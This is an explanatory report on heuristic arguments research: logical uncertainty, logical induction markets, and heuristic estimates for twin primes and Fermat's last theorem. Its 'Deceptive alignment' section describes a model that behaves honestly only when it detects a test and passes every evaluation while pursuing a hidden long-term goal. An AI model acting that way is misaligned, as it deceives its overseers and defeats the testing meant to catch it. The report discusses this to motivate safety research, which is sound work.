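# Heuristic arguments research and its descent from the logical uncertainty problem

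## Uncertainty about mathematical facts and about neural networks

Heuristic arguments research is a branch of AI safety theory that aims to find exact rules for making a good guess at a calculation's result from its structure, when nobody can prove the result and computing it is impractical. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit organisation, has worked on such rules since 2022 and hopes to apply them to neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. ARC's researchers took over part of the older problem of logical uncertainty, which is how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it can neither prove nor refute.

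### A bet on a digit of π

The definition of π fixes every digit, so the claim "the trillionth decimal digit of π is even" is already either true or false. Still, a person who cannot work out the digit would treat a bet on it like a bet on a coin flip. They would pay up to about fifty cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if the digit is even, because five of the ten possible digits are even and they have no reason to favour any one of them.

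A team led by the Japanese computer scientist Yasumasa Kanada has calculated π past this point, to more than 1.24 trillion decimals, as Science News reported, so the bet only makes sense for someone who cannot look the answer up. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, used the $10^{100}$th digit instead, which nobody has the computing power to reach. The fair price is still fifty cents, which reflects what the bettor knows rather than a theorem about π. Mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π in the long run, though according to MathWorld the counts so far show no statistically significant departure from equal frequencies. Even such a proof would not determine this particular digit.

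Mathematicians make guesses of this kind all the time. Before trying any divisors, a mathematician might reasonably assign a probability of about $1/\ln N$ that a large number $N$ is prime, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a number of a hundred digits. If the mathematician then notices that the last digit is a 4, the probability drops to zero, even though the number hasn't changed and the mathematician has only thought about it a little longer.

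Ordinary probability theory has no room for any of this. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, since every way for A to hold is also a way for B to hold. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, applied the rule to a digit of π. Write φ for the claim that the digit is even, and suppose that it is. A long but finite calculation then proves φ from the axioms of arithmetic, and a claim with a proof follows from anything at all, including the fact that 1 + 1 = 2. So

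$$P(\varphi) \;\geq\; P(1+1=2) \;=\; 1.$$

If the digit is odd, the same steps give the denial of φ probability 1 and φ probability 0, so the answer cannot be one half in either case. Philosophers call this feature of the theory *logical omniscience*, because it describes a reasoner who already has every logical consequence of their beliefs. Such a reasoner can stay unsure only about mathematical statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and the axioms settle every digit of π.

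The standard defence of the probability rules makes the difficulty worse. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that a person who breaks the rules will accept some set of bets that is certain to lose money, called a Dutch book. By that test the fifty-cent bettor is irrational, because anyone who has computed the digit and found it odd can sell the ticket for fifty cents and never have to pay out. But the bettor could pass the test only by computing every digit that might come up in a bet, which a reasoner with limited resources cannot do.

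Garrabrant and colleagues distinguished two kinds of uncertainty with an example that applies directly to AI. In it, an observer has read the full program running on a computer with an input wire and an output wire, but doesn't know the output. If this is because the input depends on a coin toss the observer didn't see, the uncertainty is empirical. Thinking won't reveal how the coin landed, but the observer can look at it and update using Bayes' theorem. If it is because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and the observer hasn't done the calculation, the uncertainty is logical, and thought alone can reduce it.

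### Expectation, correlation and sampling

A few terms from probability recur throughout this report. If a whole number is picked at random from 1 to 12, its *expectation* is 6.5, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Its *variance* measures spread and is the expectation of the squared distance from that average, about 11.9. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 3.5, and gives a typical distance from the average.

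Two events are *independent* when learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their probabilities. Among the numbers from 1 to 12, half are even, a third are multiples of 3, and a sixth (6 and 12) are both, which matches 1/2 × 1/3. Being even and being a multiple of 4 are *correlated*. The product of their probabilities is 1/8, but every multiple of 4 is even, so a quarter of the numbers are both. The *covariance* of two quantities $X$ and $Y$ is $\mathbb{E}[XY] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes expectation, and their correlation is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Independent quantities have zero correlation, but quantities with zero correlation can still be dependent.

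These terms also apply to settled facts if they are read as describing a bettor. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats a subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. Such a gambler might give one party a 52 per cent chance of winning an election and the trillionth digit of π a 50 per cent chance of being even. The gambler would see zero correlation between the two, because news about either would not change the odds the gambler gives for the other. The gambler might well see a positive correlation between P ≠ NP and EXP ≠ NEXP, two unproved conjectures about the difficulty of computation, though Winer adds that reasonable people can disagree about how large it is.

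When an average is too hard to calculate, the usual remedy is to estimate it by *random sampling*, also called Monte Carlo, which means drawing $N$ cases at random, measuring each one, and averaging the results. Variances of independent quantities add, so if one draw has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of $N$ draws has variance $N\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$, so the average has variance $\sigma^2/N$ and a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. For a yes-or-no question with near-even odds, $\sigma$ is about one half. A hundred draws then leave an error of about 5 percentage points and ten thousand draws leave about half a point, so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many draws.

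### A trained network as a known computation

A *neural network* is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is a list of numbers, which may stand for the pixels of an image or the words of a question. Each layer of the network forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes each sum through a fixed function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The multipliers in the sums are the *weights*, and each unit that forms one sum and applies the function is a neuron. The plainest design, the *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), has nothing else in it. An MLP with three sets of weights $W_1, W_2, W_3$ and fixed function $\phi$ computes

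$$f(x) = W_3\,\phi\big(W_2\,\phi(W_1 x)\big).$$

Developers set a network's weights by training, not by hand. They start with random weights, run the network on examples, and score its mistakes with a number called the loss. *Gradient descent* then computes whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in that direction. Training repeats this process a vast number of times. The resulting network can perform very well even though nobody designed the method it uses.

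Anyone who has the finished file can read every weight in it, and the weights determine the output for every input. They therefore also determine the network's average behaviour, just as the definition of π determines its digits. But computing that average exactly can be impractical. A network that takes only 100 yes-or-no inputs has $2^{100}$ possible inputs, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need some 40 trillion years. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, imagined the more practical case of generating random mathematics problems from a simple recipe and giving them to the language model GPT-5.6. The model will solve them at a high rate, but at present the only way to find the rate is to run the model and count.

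One can calculate the average output of a small enough piece of a network without running it. For example, suppose one neuron computes $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and replaces negative results with zero, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent draws from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with variance 9 + 16 = 25 and standard deviation 5. A standard formula then gives the neuron's average output as $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.995. This calculation uses the weights and no sample inputs, whereas an estimate from ten thousand random runs would typically miss the true value by about 0.03. The next layer is harder because the numbers that reach it no longer follow a bell curve, and they are correlated because they all come from the same $x_1$ and $x_2$. Tracking all these relations exactly soon takes too much computation, so one has to decide which of them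 to ignore.

The analogy with π has limits. The bettor cannot learn about the trillionth digit by sampling, but a network's developers can always sample its outputs, so a method that works from the weights has to compete with sampling, which already works quite well. Questions about a model in public use are also only partly logical. Winer points out that studying the weights could not show how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, which has to be measured.

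### Deceptive alignment

Sampling is easy, so any alternative needs a justification. One is that the 1/√N rule holds only if the samples come from the same source as the cases one cares about. That condition can fail under *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but is disposed to behave badly later. ("Aligned" here means, roughly, that a system does what people intend.) If a model gives honest answers only when the input shows signs of being a test, ten thousand test questions will yield an honesty estimate near 100 per cent with a tiny sampling error, and a million more will reduce that error without correcting the estimate.

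Christiano described how training could produce a system that passes its evaluations despite having a bad disposition. Current systems can already tell when they are being evaluated. If gradient descent happened to push a capable enough system towards an ambitious long-term goal that wide deployment would serve, passing every evaluation would serve that goal too. Training would reward the good test results, and further training might make the system more capable without correcting the goal. Christiano says this may happen as systems get smarter, but that today's systems fixate on the short-term task in front of them. If it did happen, the weights would contain the bad disposition but the test results would not reveal it. This is the main reason ARC wants estimates that never assume unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen.

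### The Alignment Research Center and its critics

The Alignment Research Center says its mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests, and that it is currently trying to outperform random sampling in understanding what networks output. It has five full-time researchers: Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he has since joined, and later evaluated advanced AI models for the US government. In August 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director, with Hilton as vice-president of research. ARC's former project for testing AI models, ARC Evals, is now a separate organisation called METR.

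ARC's way of working is closer to theoretical computer science than to most AI research. Its researchers discard a proposed method as soon as they can tell a plausible story about how it would eventually fail, often before writing any code. This lets them get through many ideas quickly, but they concede that they may miss methods that would work in practice because realistic networks have some helpful structure.

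Researchers hold three broad positions on where the missing probabilities should come from and what they might be good for. In the logical uncertainty tradition, Garrabrant and colleagues would have a reasoner learn them from experience, so that the price of a one-dollar bet that a distant digit of π is even settles at fifty cents because about half of the earlier digits were even. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out ARC's alternative, which is to deduce the estimate from the structure of the calculation, treating its parts as unrelated by default and revising the estimate when someone points out a relation. Sceptics doubt that this deductive approach will produce either a unified theory or a working tool for AI safety.

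## Logical induction and earlier theories of logical uncertainty

### What earlier theories required

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage objected that computing a remote digit of π before betting on it could cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking addressed the problem in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) by relaxing the probability rule for implications, so that it applies to a person only after they have proved that one claim implies another. Under this relaxed rule, the fifty-cent bettor is not irrational. But Garrabrant and colleagues objected that it leaves open the main question of what probabilities the bettor should assign before finding a proof.

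The logician Haim Gaifman had begun at the opposite end in 1964, with the beliefs a reasoner would reach after unlimited thought. Gaifman wanted these to be *coherent*. Coherent probabilities give every theorem probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0, and they add up correctly for claims that exclude each other. They amount to a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of marking every sentence true or false. Gaifman also proposed a condition on generalisations. If ψ(x) is a claim about the number x, then

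$$P(\forall x\,\psi(x)) \;=\; \lim_{n\to\infty} P\big(\psi(1)\wedge\dots\wedge\psi(n)\big),$$

so a reasoner who checks more and more cases and finds no exception should approach certainty that there is none. In a 2004 paper Gaifman turned to reasoners with limited resources, and asked for coherence only within a finite stock of sentences and only as far as the reasoner's means of deduction reach.

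Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, kept Gaifman's condition on generalisations. They found a *prior*, a set of starting probabilities for a reasoner with no evidence, that meets this condition and also gives every consistent claim some chance of being true. But Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program can even approximate it. Gaifman's condition makes approximation impossible. Once the axioms of arithmetic are assumed, a coherent prior that meets the condition gives probability 1 to every true statement about the whole numbers, provable or not. No program can sort the true statements from the false ones, even if it can keep revising its answers forever.

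Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) sought instead coherent probabilities that a program can approximate. An existing prior over strings of bits would leave some probability on the denial of a sentence the reasoner had already accepted, because it treats sentences as meaningless strings. Demski therefore proposed building a theory at random, by drawing sentences, short ones more often than long ones, and keeping each one that doesn't contradict those already kept. The probability of a claim is the chance that the finished theory contains it.

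The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, held a workshop in December 2013 where participants found a flaw in Demski's prior. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* gives the example of a property that exactly 90 per cent of the numbers up to $10^{100}$ have, and a number $n$ in that range that is easy to define but far too hard to compute, such as the last hundred digits before the decimal point of $7^{7^{7^7}}\pi$. A sensible reasoner would say that $n$ has the property with probability 0.9, but Demski's prior gives about 0.5. A random theory can contain the 90 per cent statement and still include either "$n$ has the property" or its denial, since $n is only one of $10^{100}$ numbers. The two sentences are about the same length, so each is about as likely to come up first.

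Jeremy Hahn required that, given that 90 per cent of a sequence of statements are true, any particular one should have a probability of about 0.9 unless logic forces another value. Hahn also wanted every sentence of length $\ell$ that logic doesn't rule out to have a probability of at least $2^{-\ell}$, so that no short claim starts with a negligible probability.

Christiano, who later founded ARC, was a student at Berkeley and a research associate at MIRI when his report *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* came out in 2014. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), he proposed a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. This required a consistency condition weak enough for a limited reasoner to meet, but strong enough that the reasoner could still draw useful inferences and learn correctly from evidence. The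 report also treated mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, which explains how an observation, such as a calculator's display, can be evidence about an abstract fact of arithmetic.

### Why MIRI cared

MIRI's researchers expected AI systems to eventually become smarter than people, and wanted to know in advance what would make such a system's reasoning trustworthy. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that almost all of that reasoning would involve logical uncertainty, which arises whenever a system works out the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a piece of software. But game theory, Bayesian networks and standard probability theory all assume a logically omniscient reasoner.

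*Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty* (2015), by the same authors, described as critical the case of a system that becomes more intelligent by rewriting its own program. Such a system has the full text of the new program but must still predict what it will do. If it predicts badly, the result could be a very powerful system that nobody intended.

Soares and Fallenstein thought the stakes were too high for engineers to just build the system and test it, and they used the history of chess to explain what a theory would add. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and a chess move doesn't. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the tree of possible continuations. Building the full tree is infeasible, but it is hard to justify confidence in a chess program's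 shortcuts without understanding the full search they approximate. MIRI wanted an equivalent ideal method for reasoning about logical facts, which on this view would be useful even if it were far too slow to run.

By then researchers had split the problem into two, as MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* explained. The first was to respect logical relations between claims, such as implication. The second was to respect frequencies among similar claims, as Hahn's 90 per cent requirement does. This includes deciding which claims count as similar. They had partial answers to each problem, but no single method for both.

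### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction does both. Garrabrant and colleagues, all then at MIRI, imagined a stock market in mathematical sentences that runs day after day, forever.

A *deductive process* supplies the market with theorems. In the standard example, its list for day $n$, written $D_n$, contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. Theorems with short proofs appear early, and others may take longer than the age of the universe to appear.

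Each day the market gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1. A share of the sentence φ is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price $P_n(\varphi)$ of 50 cents on day $n$ means a probability of one half.

The *traders* are programs that place orders to buy and sell shares at the day's prices. They have to be efficient, which means that the time a trader takes to produce its orders for day $n$ may grow like $n^2$ or $n^5$ but not like $2^n$. One simple trader compares the prices of φ and the equivalent sentence "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one.

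The size of an order must also change gradually as prices change. Standard methods of logic allow one to write a sentence that is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought this sentence at any price below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more, there would be no price at which the trading stopped. If orders can only change gradually, there must be a price between the buying prices and the selling prices at which the trader does neither.

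Beating the market needs a careful definition, because many shares take ages to pay out and some never do. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings each day in every way the truth could still turn out, given the theorems released so far. Let $T_i$ be the trader's net trade on day $i$, including the cash it paid or received, and let $W$ be an assignment of true or false to every sentence that fits the theorems in $D_n$. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of values

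$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ fits } D_n \Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, its possible losses stay below some fixed sum while its possible gains grow forever.

For example, suppose the market sells "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 100. Until then, the deductive process has not ruled out that the shares are worthless, so the trader could lose up to $49.50. From day 100 on, every share is worth a dollar and each new purchase earns 50 cents, so this trader exploits the market.

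A trader can also profit from sentences that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, those shares are together worth at least $10, whichever of φ and ψ is true.

A market is a *logical inductor* if it satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, which is that no efficient trader exploits it. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe this as the condition that no polynomial-time strategy with finite risk tolerance earns unbounded profits. The criterion is weaker than the traditional ban on Dutch books, because it allows a single sure win by someone who has computed a digit of π and forbids only efficient strategies that can keep winning forever at limited risk.

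### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable market can satisfy the criterion by writing an algorithm that computes its prices. The result isn't obvious, because there are infinitely many efficient traders.

The case of a single trader shows the main idea. A list of prices can be adjusted by raising the price of each sentence the trader would buy and lowering the price of each one it would sell, while keeping every price between zero and one dollar. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader places no orders for shares priced strictly between zero and one dollar. It might still buy a share for a full dollar or sell one for nothing, but neither trade can make a profit. The algorithm searches for prices close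 enough to these that the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, which adds up to no more than one dollar over all time.

The algorithm works through an infinite list of traders, adding more each day. It merges their orders into those of one combined trader and sets prices so that this trader can never gain more than a dollar. A reckless trader's losses could cancel out the others' profits, so the algorithm includes many copies of each trader, each with a different cap on its losses, and weights the copies so that their combined losses stay finite. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, one of its copies would have a cap high enough never to restrict it, and the combined trader would exploit the market too. Because the combined trader's gains are limited, no trader on the list can exploit the market.

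### Pricing a digit of π

Consider the claims "digit number $A(n)$ of π is a 7", one for each day $n$, where $A$ is a function that grows extremely fast, such as the Ackermann function that Garrabrant and colleagues used. Each claim is easy to write down, and the deductive process eventually settles it, but for large $n$ only long after day $n$.

Suppose that the price of the $n$th claim on day $n$ kept returning to 15 cents. A trader could sell one share at that price, wait until the deductive process settled the digit, and then sell another. If a tenth of the digits it bets on are 7s, a thousand sales bring in $150 and cost about $100 in payouts, and the profit keeps growing. Because the trader waits between sales, it never has more than one unsettled share, and because the frequency of 7s settles to a tenth, an early run of 7s can set it back only by a finite amount. This trader would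 exploit the market, which no efficient trader can do, so the price can't keep returning to 15 cents. A trader that buys shares rules out 5 cents in the same way, and similar traders rule out every price except 10 cents, so the price of the $n$th claim on day $n$ approaches 10 cents.

The argument relies on the unproved assumption that 7s make up a tenth of the digits in every subsequence of π that an efficient trader could pick out. If 7s were more common on even-numbered days, a trader could buy only on those days, and the prices for even and odd days would move apart. The figure of one tenth doesn't have to be built into the algorithm, because it comes from the earlier digits. When the deductive process settles a digit, the price of the claim about it moves from 10 cents to a dollar or zero.

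### The main theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues proved most of their other results in a similar way, by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property in question. The simplest of these results is that prices converge. If the price of a sentence kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could make at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense.

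Prices can also become accurate long before proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. The claim can be proved for any one input by running the program, which might take centuries. In a logical inductor, the price on day $n$ of the claim about input $n$ approaches a dollar as $n$ grows, however long the program takes. Garrabrant and colleagues proved this for any sequence of provable claims that an efficient program can write out. They compared the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

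Prices come to reflect logical relations in the same way. Even if nobody can predict which of the three outputs the program will give, the prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" come to add up to about a dollar, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all three together.

The prices are also *calibrated*, meaning roughly that if the fraction of true claims among those priced near 80 cents in a sequence settles down, it settles near 80 per cent. One could easily fake this by pricing some claims one was sure were true at 80 cents, to raise the fraction. A stronger theorem rules out any bias that an efficient method could detect in such well-behaved sequences.

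Other results concern a market's prices for sentences about its own prices. Today's price of a claim comes to match today's estimate of its future price, so no correction is foreseeable. And the probability of a claim, conditional on its price later rising above 95 cents, is at least about 95 per cent, even if the claim looks unlikely now. This property is known as self-trust. It holds even though some sentences refer to their own prices, such as one that is true exactly if its price is below 50 cents. A logical inductor's price for such a sentence approaches 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

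The consistency of arithmetic shows how the theory treats questions that the axioms leave open. If arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function $f$, the price on day $n$ of "no contradiction has a proof shorter than $f(n)$ symbols" approaches a dollar as $n$ grows. By Gödel's theorem, the axioms can neither prove nor refute "arithmetic is consistent", so the price of that sentence settles strictly between zero and a dollar. Gaifman's condition would have required certainty here, but Garrabrant and colleagues gave it up because no computable method can satisfy both it and coherence.

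"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that writers on logical uncertainty had wanted from a good reasoner, and its algorithm has 12 of them. The algorithm was designed for only two, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders. The best argument for the theory is that the other ten followed from these. Bayesian probability draws much of its support from the fact that its rules all follow from the ban on Dutch books, and logical induction derives its properties from a similar condition for reasoners who can't prove everything.

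### What the theory leaves out

The guarantees are *asymptotic*, meaning that they describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit, and the known bounds on how soon it happens are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if one takes a logical inductor and sets every price on day 23 to zero, the result is still a logical inductor. The same is true if one sets every price on the first billion days to zero. The criterion therefore does not constrain the price of any particular sentence on any particular day.

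Even in the long run, the prices can look miscalibrated. A billion consecutive claims in a sequence might all depend on whether the same remote digit of π is even. Fifty cents is the right price for each, but if the digit turns out to be even, the market will have assigned a probability of one half to a billion true claims. If later and larger blocks keep alternating between false and true, the fraction of true claims never converges, and the calibration theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning to the right value.

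The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. It has to simulate more and more traders and search for prices that none of them can exploit, and it can't focus on a particular question. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". That is acceptable by the standard of Shannon's chess player, since they set out to define good reasoning rather than build a fast reasoner. But even a faster logical inductor would offer no guarantee about its answer to a single question by a deadline, such as what the average output of a particular neural network is. ARC's researchers later set out to estimate individual quantities of this kind.

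## Heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

Number theorists routinely estimate quantities about which they can prove very little, and Christiano and colleagues set out to turn their informal method into rules that a program could follow. The method is ordinary deduction plus one default assumption, the *presumption of independence*. If someone has estimates for the probabilities of two events $A$ and $B$ but knows nothing about how the events are related, they treat them as independent and estimate

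$$P(A \wedge B) \;\approx\; P(A)\,P(B).$$

For two quantities, the default is $\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$, which assumes that their covariance is zero. Anyone who later finds a relation between the two should revise the estimate. Philosophers call such reasoning *defeasible*, meaning that further arguments can overturn a conclusion even if every step was reasonable at the time.

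### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many such pairs, has been very hard to prove. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. According to 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026), a Chinese news report, other mathematicians soon lowered this bound to 246, where it stayed for about twelve years. Within a few days around the start of September 2026, the Oxford mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240 and AI systems lowered it to 212 and then 186. As of 4 September 2026, no one had proved the result for a gap of 2.

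A heuristic estimate takes only a few lines. By the prime number theorem, a random number $x$ up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, and the same goes for $x+2$. Nobody can calculate the probability that both are prime, so the presumption of independence supplies $1/\ln^2 N$, and the expected number of twin prime pairs up to $N$ is

$$\frac{N}{\ln^2 N}.$$

This grows without limit as $N$ grows. If one also treats different pairs as independent of each other, the twin prime conjecture gets probability 1.

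The two events do have a known relation, however. Every prime $x$ above 2 is odd, which makes $x+2$ odd as well and doubles its chance of being prime. Other small primes pull slightly the other way. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$, but $x$ and $x+2$ both avoid it only when $x$ leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3. That multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The same comparison gives 15/16 for the prime 5 and 35/36 for 7, and the product over all primes is

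$$2 \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{15}{16} \times \tfrac{35}{36} \times \cdots \;\approx\; 1.32.$$

G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured that no further correction matters in the long run. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large Prime Gaps and Probabilistic Models*, state the general version of their formula. Take $k$ shifts, here the two shifts 0 and 2, and let $r_p$ be the number of different remainders that they leave on division by the prime $p$. The correction factor is then a product over all primes:

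$$\prod_{p} \frac{1 - r_p/p}{(1 - 1/p)^k}.$$

The correction makes the estimate much more accurate. A finer version of the estimate adds up $1/\ln^2 t$ over all $t$ up to $N$, because smaller numbers are more often prime. For $N$ = 100 million, this gives about 333,530 pairs without the factor of 1.32 and about 440,368 with it, compared with a true count of 440,312.

The same first step fails completely for pairs $(x, x+1)$. It again gives $N/\ln^2 N$ prime pairs and probability 1 that there are infinitely many, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only prime pair is (2, 3). In the Hardy–Littlewood formula, the shifts 0 and 1 leave both possible remainders on division by 2, so the numerator for $p = 2$ is $1 - 2/2 = 0$ and the product is zero. Until someone notices that one of the numbers must be even, the argument for consecutive primes looks as good as the argument for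 twin primes.

Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty, the first of which is chance. They estimate that a random $x$ between 10,000 and 10,100 has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of starting a twin prime pair, which gives about one expected pair in that range. If these chances are independent, the range would contain no pairs about 37 per cent of the time and four or more about 2 per cent of the time. It actually contains four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. A more exact density and the factor of 1.32 raise the expected number to about 1.6 and the probability of at least four pairs to about 7 per cent.

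The second kind comes from defeasibility, and the probabilities don't include it. The estimate for consecutive primes had probability 1 and was wrong. A heuristic probability of 1 means only that chance is no longer a source of doubt, given the relations people have pointed out so far.

### Fermat's last theorem

Fermat's last theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s, so one can compare the heuristic answer with the truth. Christiano and colleagues use a standard heuristic argument that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam published in 1971.

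Let $b$ be no larger than $a$. Then $a^n + b^n$ lies above $a^n$ and no higher than $2a^n$, a range that contains $a^n$ whole numbers. Exactly $a$ of them have the form $a^n + b^n$, one for each $b$, and about $(2^{1/n}-1)\,a$ are perfect $n$th powers. If these two properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for a given $a$ is

$$a^n \times \frac{a}{a^n} \times \frac{(2^{1/n}-1)\,a}{a^n} \;=\; \frac{2^{1/n}-1}{a^{\,n-2}}.$$

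For $n = 2$, the expected number of solutions for each $a$ doesn't shrink as $a$ grows, so there should be many solutions, and there are, such as 3² + 4² = 5². For $n = 3$, it shrinks like $1/a$, and the total over all $a$ still grows without limit, though very slowly. For $n \geq 4$, the total is finite and small. Treating different values of $a$ as independent, Christiano and colleagues get a 2.8 per cent probability of at least one solution for $n = 4$, 0.14 per cent for $n = 5$, and 0.005 per cent for all larger $n$ together.

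Further arguments adjust the figure for $n = 4$. The smallest $a$ that contributes is 6, with a probability of about 0.5 per cent. The only fourth power in its range is $7^4 = 2401$, and $2401 - 6^4 = 1105$ lies between $5^4$ and $6^4$, so $a = 6$ gives no solution and the total falls to 2.3 per cent. Multiplying a solution by a whole number produces another, so only solutions without a common factor need to be counted, which lowers the total to 1.4 per cent. Fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7 per cent. Fourth powers always leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 5, which raises it to 2.2 per cent. Checking a modest number of small cases then brings the probability that no solution exists to 99.99 per cent.

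For $n = 3$ the method gives the wrong answer. It predicts about one solution with $a$ and $b$ up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million, but there are none. With three expected, that would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time ($e^{-3}$), which is a reason to look for a relation that the argument missed. The relation is that if $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$, then $u^3 + v^3 = w^3$, where

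$$\begin{aligned} u &= a^9 + 6a^6b^3 + 3a^3b^6 - b^9,\\ v &= -a^9 + 3a^6b^3 + 6a^3b^6 + b^9,\\ w &= 3abc\,(a^6 + a^3b^3 + b^6). \end{aligned}$$

One solution would therefore generate an endless chain of larger ones, so solutions for different values of $a$ don't occur independently. More careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none of any size, and the probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0. Mathematicians found this structure centuries before Wiles's proof. This fits a broader conjecture by Christiano and colleagues that every true statement has some heuristic argument that makes it plausible.

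They regard the cubic case as unusual. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that $a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4$ has no solutions either. The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread, and in 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong. The smallest solution is

$$95800^4 + 217519^4 + 414560^4 = 422481^4.$$

### Tao's heuristics and random models of the primes

Christiano and colleagues credit the presumption of independence to the mathematician Terence Tao, who stated it in a 2012 blog post as the "basic heuristic" that events with no obvious reason to be strongly correlated should behave as if they were independent. Under his "advanced heuristic," events with an obvious correlation and no other suspected correlations should behave as if independent once one accounts for the source of the obvious one, as the factor of 1.32 does for remainders on division by small primes. Mathematicians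 can apply both heuristics because they have a sense of which correlations are obvious, but a program would need an exact rule for identifying them.

A random model is the closest existing thing to an exact rule. In 1936 Harald Cramér replaced the primes with a random set that includes each number $n$ from 3 upwards with probability $1/\ln n$, independently of the others. If something is almost certainly true of the random set, it is a reasonable guess about the primes. For example, the longest gap between neighbouring members of the set up to $x$ is almost certainly close to $\ln^2 x$.

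Because Cramér's set is built without regard to divisibility, it contains infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers, and even triples. Andrew Granville fixed this by removing every number with a small prime factor and raising the probability for the rest to compensate. As Banks and colleagues explain, the repaired model agrees with the Hardy–Littlewood formula, but its longest gaps are at least about $1.12\ln^2 x$. In tables of the real primes up to $10^{18}$, the largest ratio of a gap to $\ln^2 x$ is about 0.92, for a gap of 1,132. This is below both models' predictions, so we cannot yet tell from the tables which model is right about gaps.

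Christiano and colleagues found such models too narrow because each one answers only a limited range of questions, and mathematicians decide informally when to rely on it. Each model also needs corrections, such as the one for twin primes, and there is no rule for which corrections to allow. If one were allowed to prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property, one could reach any conclusion by choosing the property carefully.

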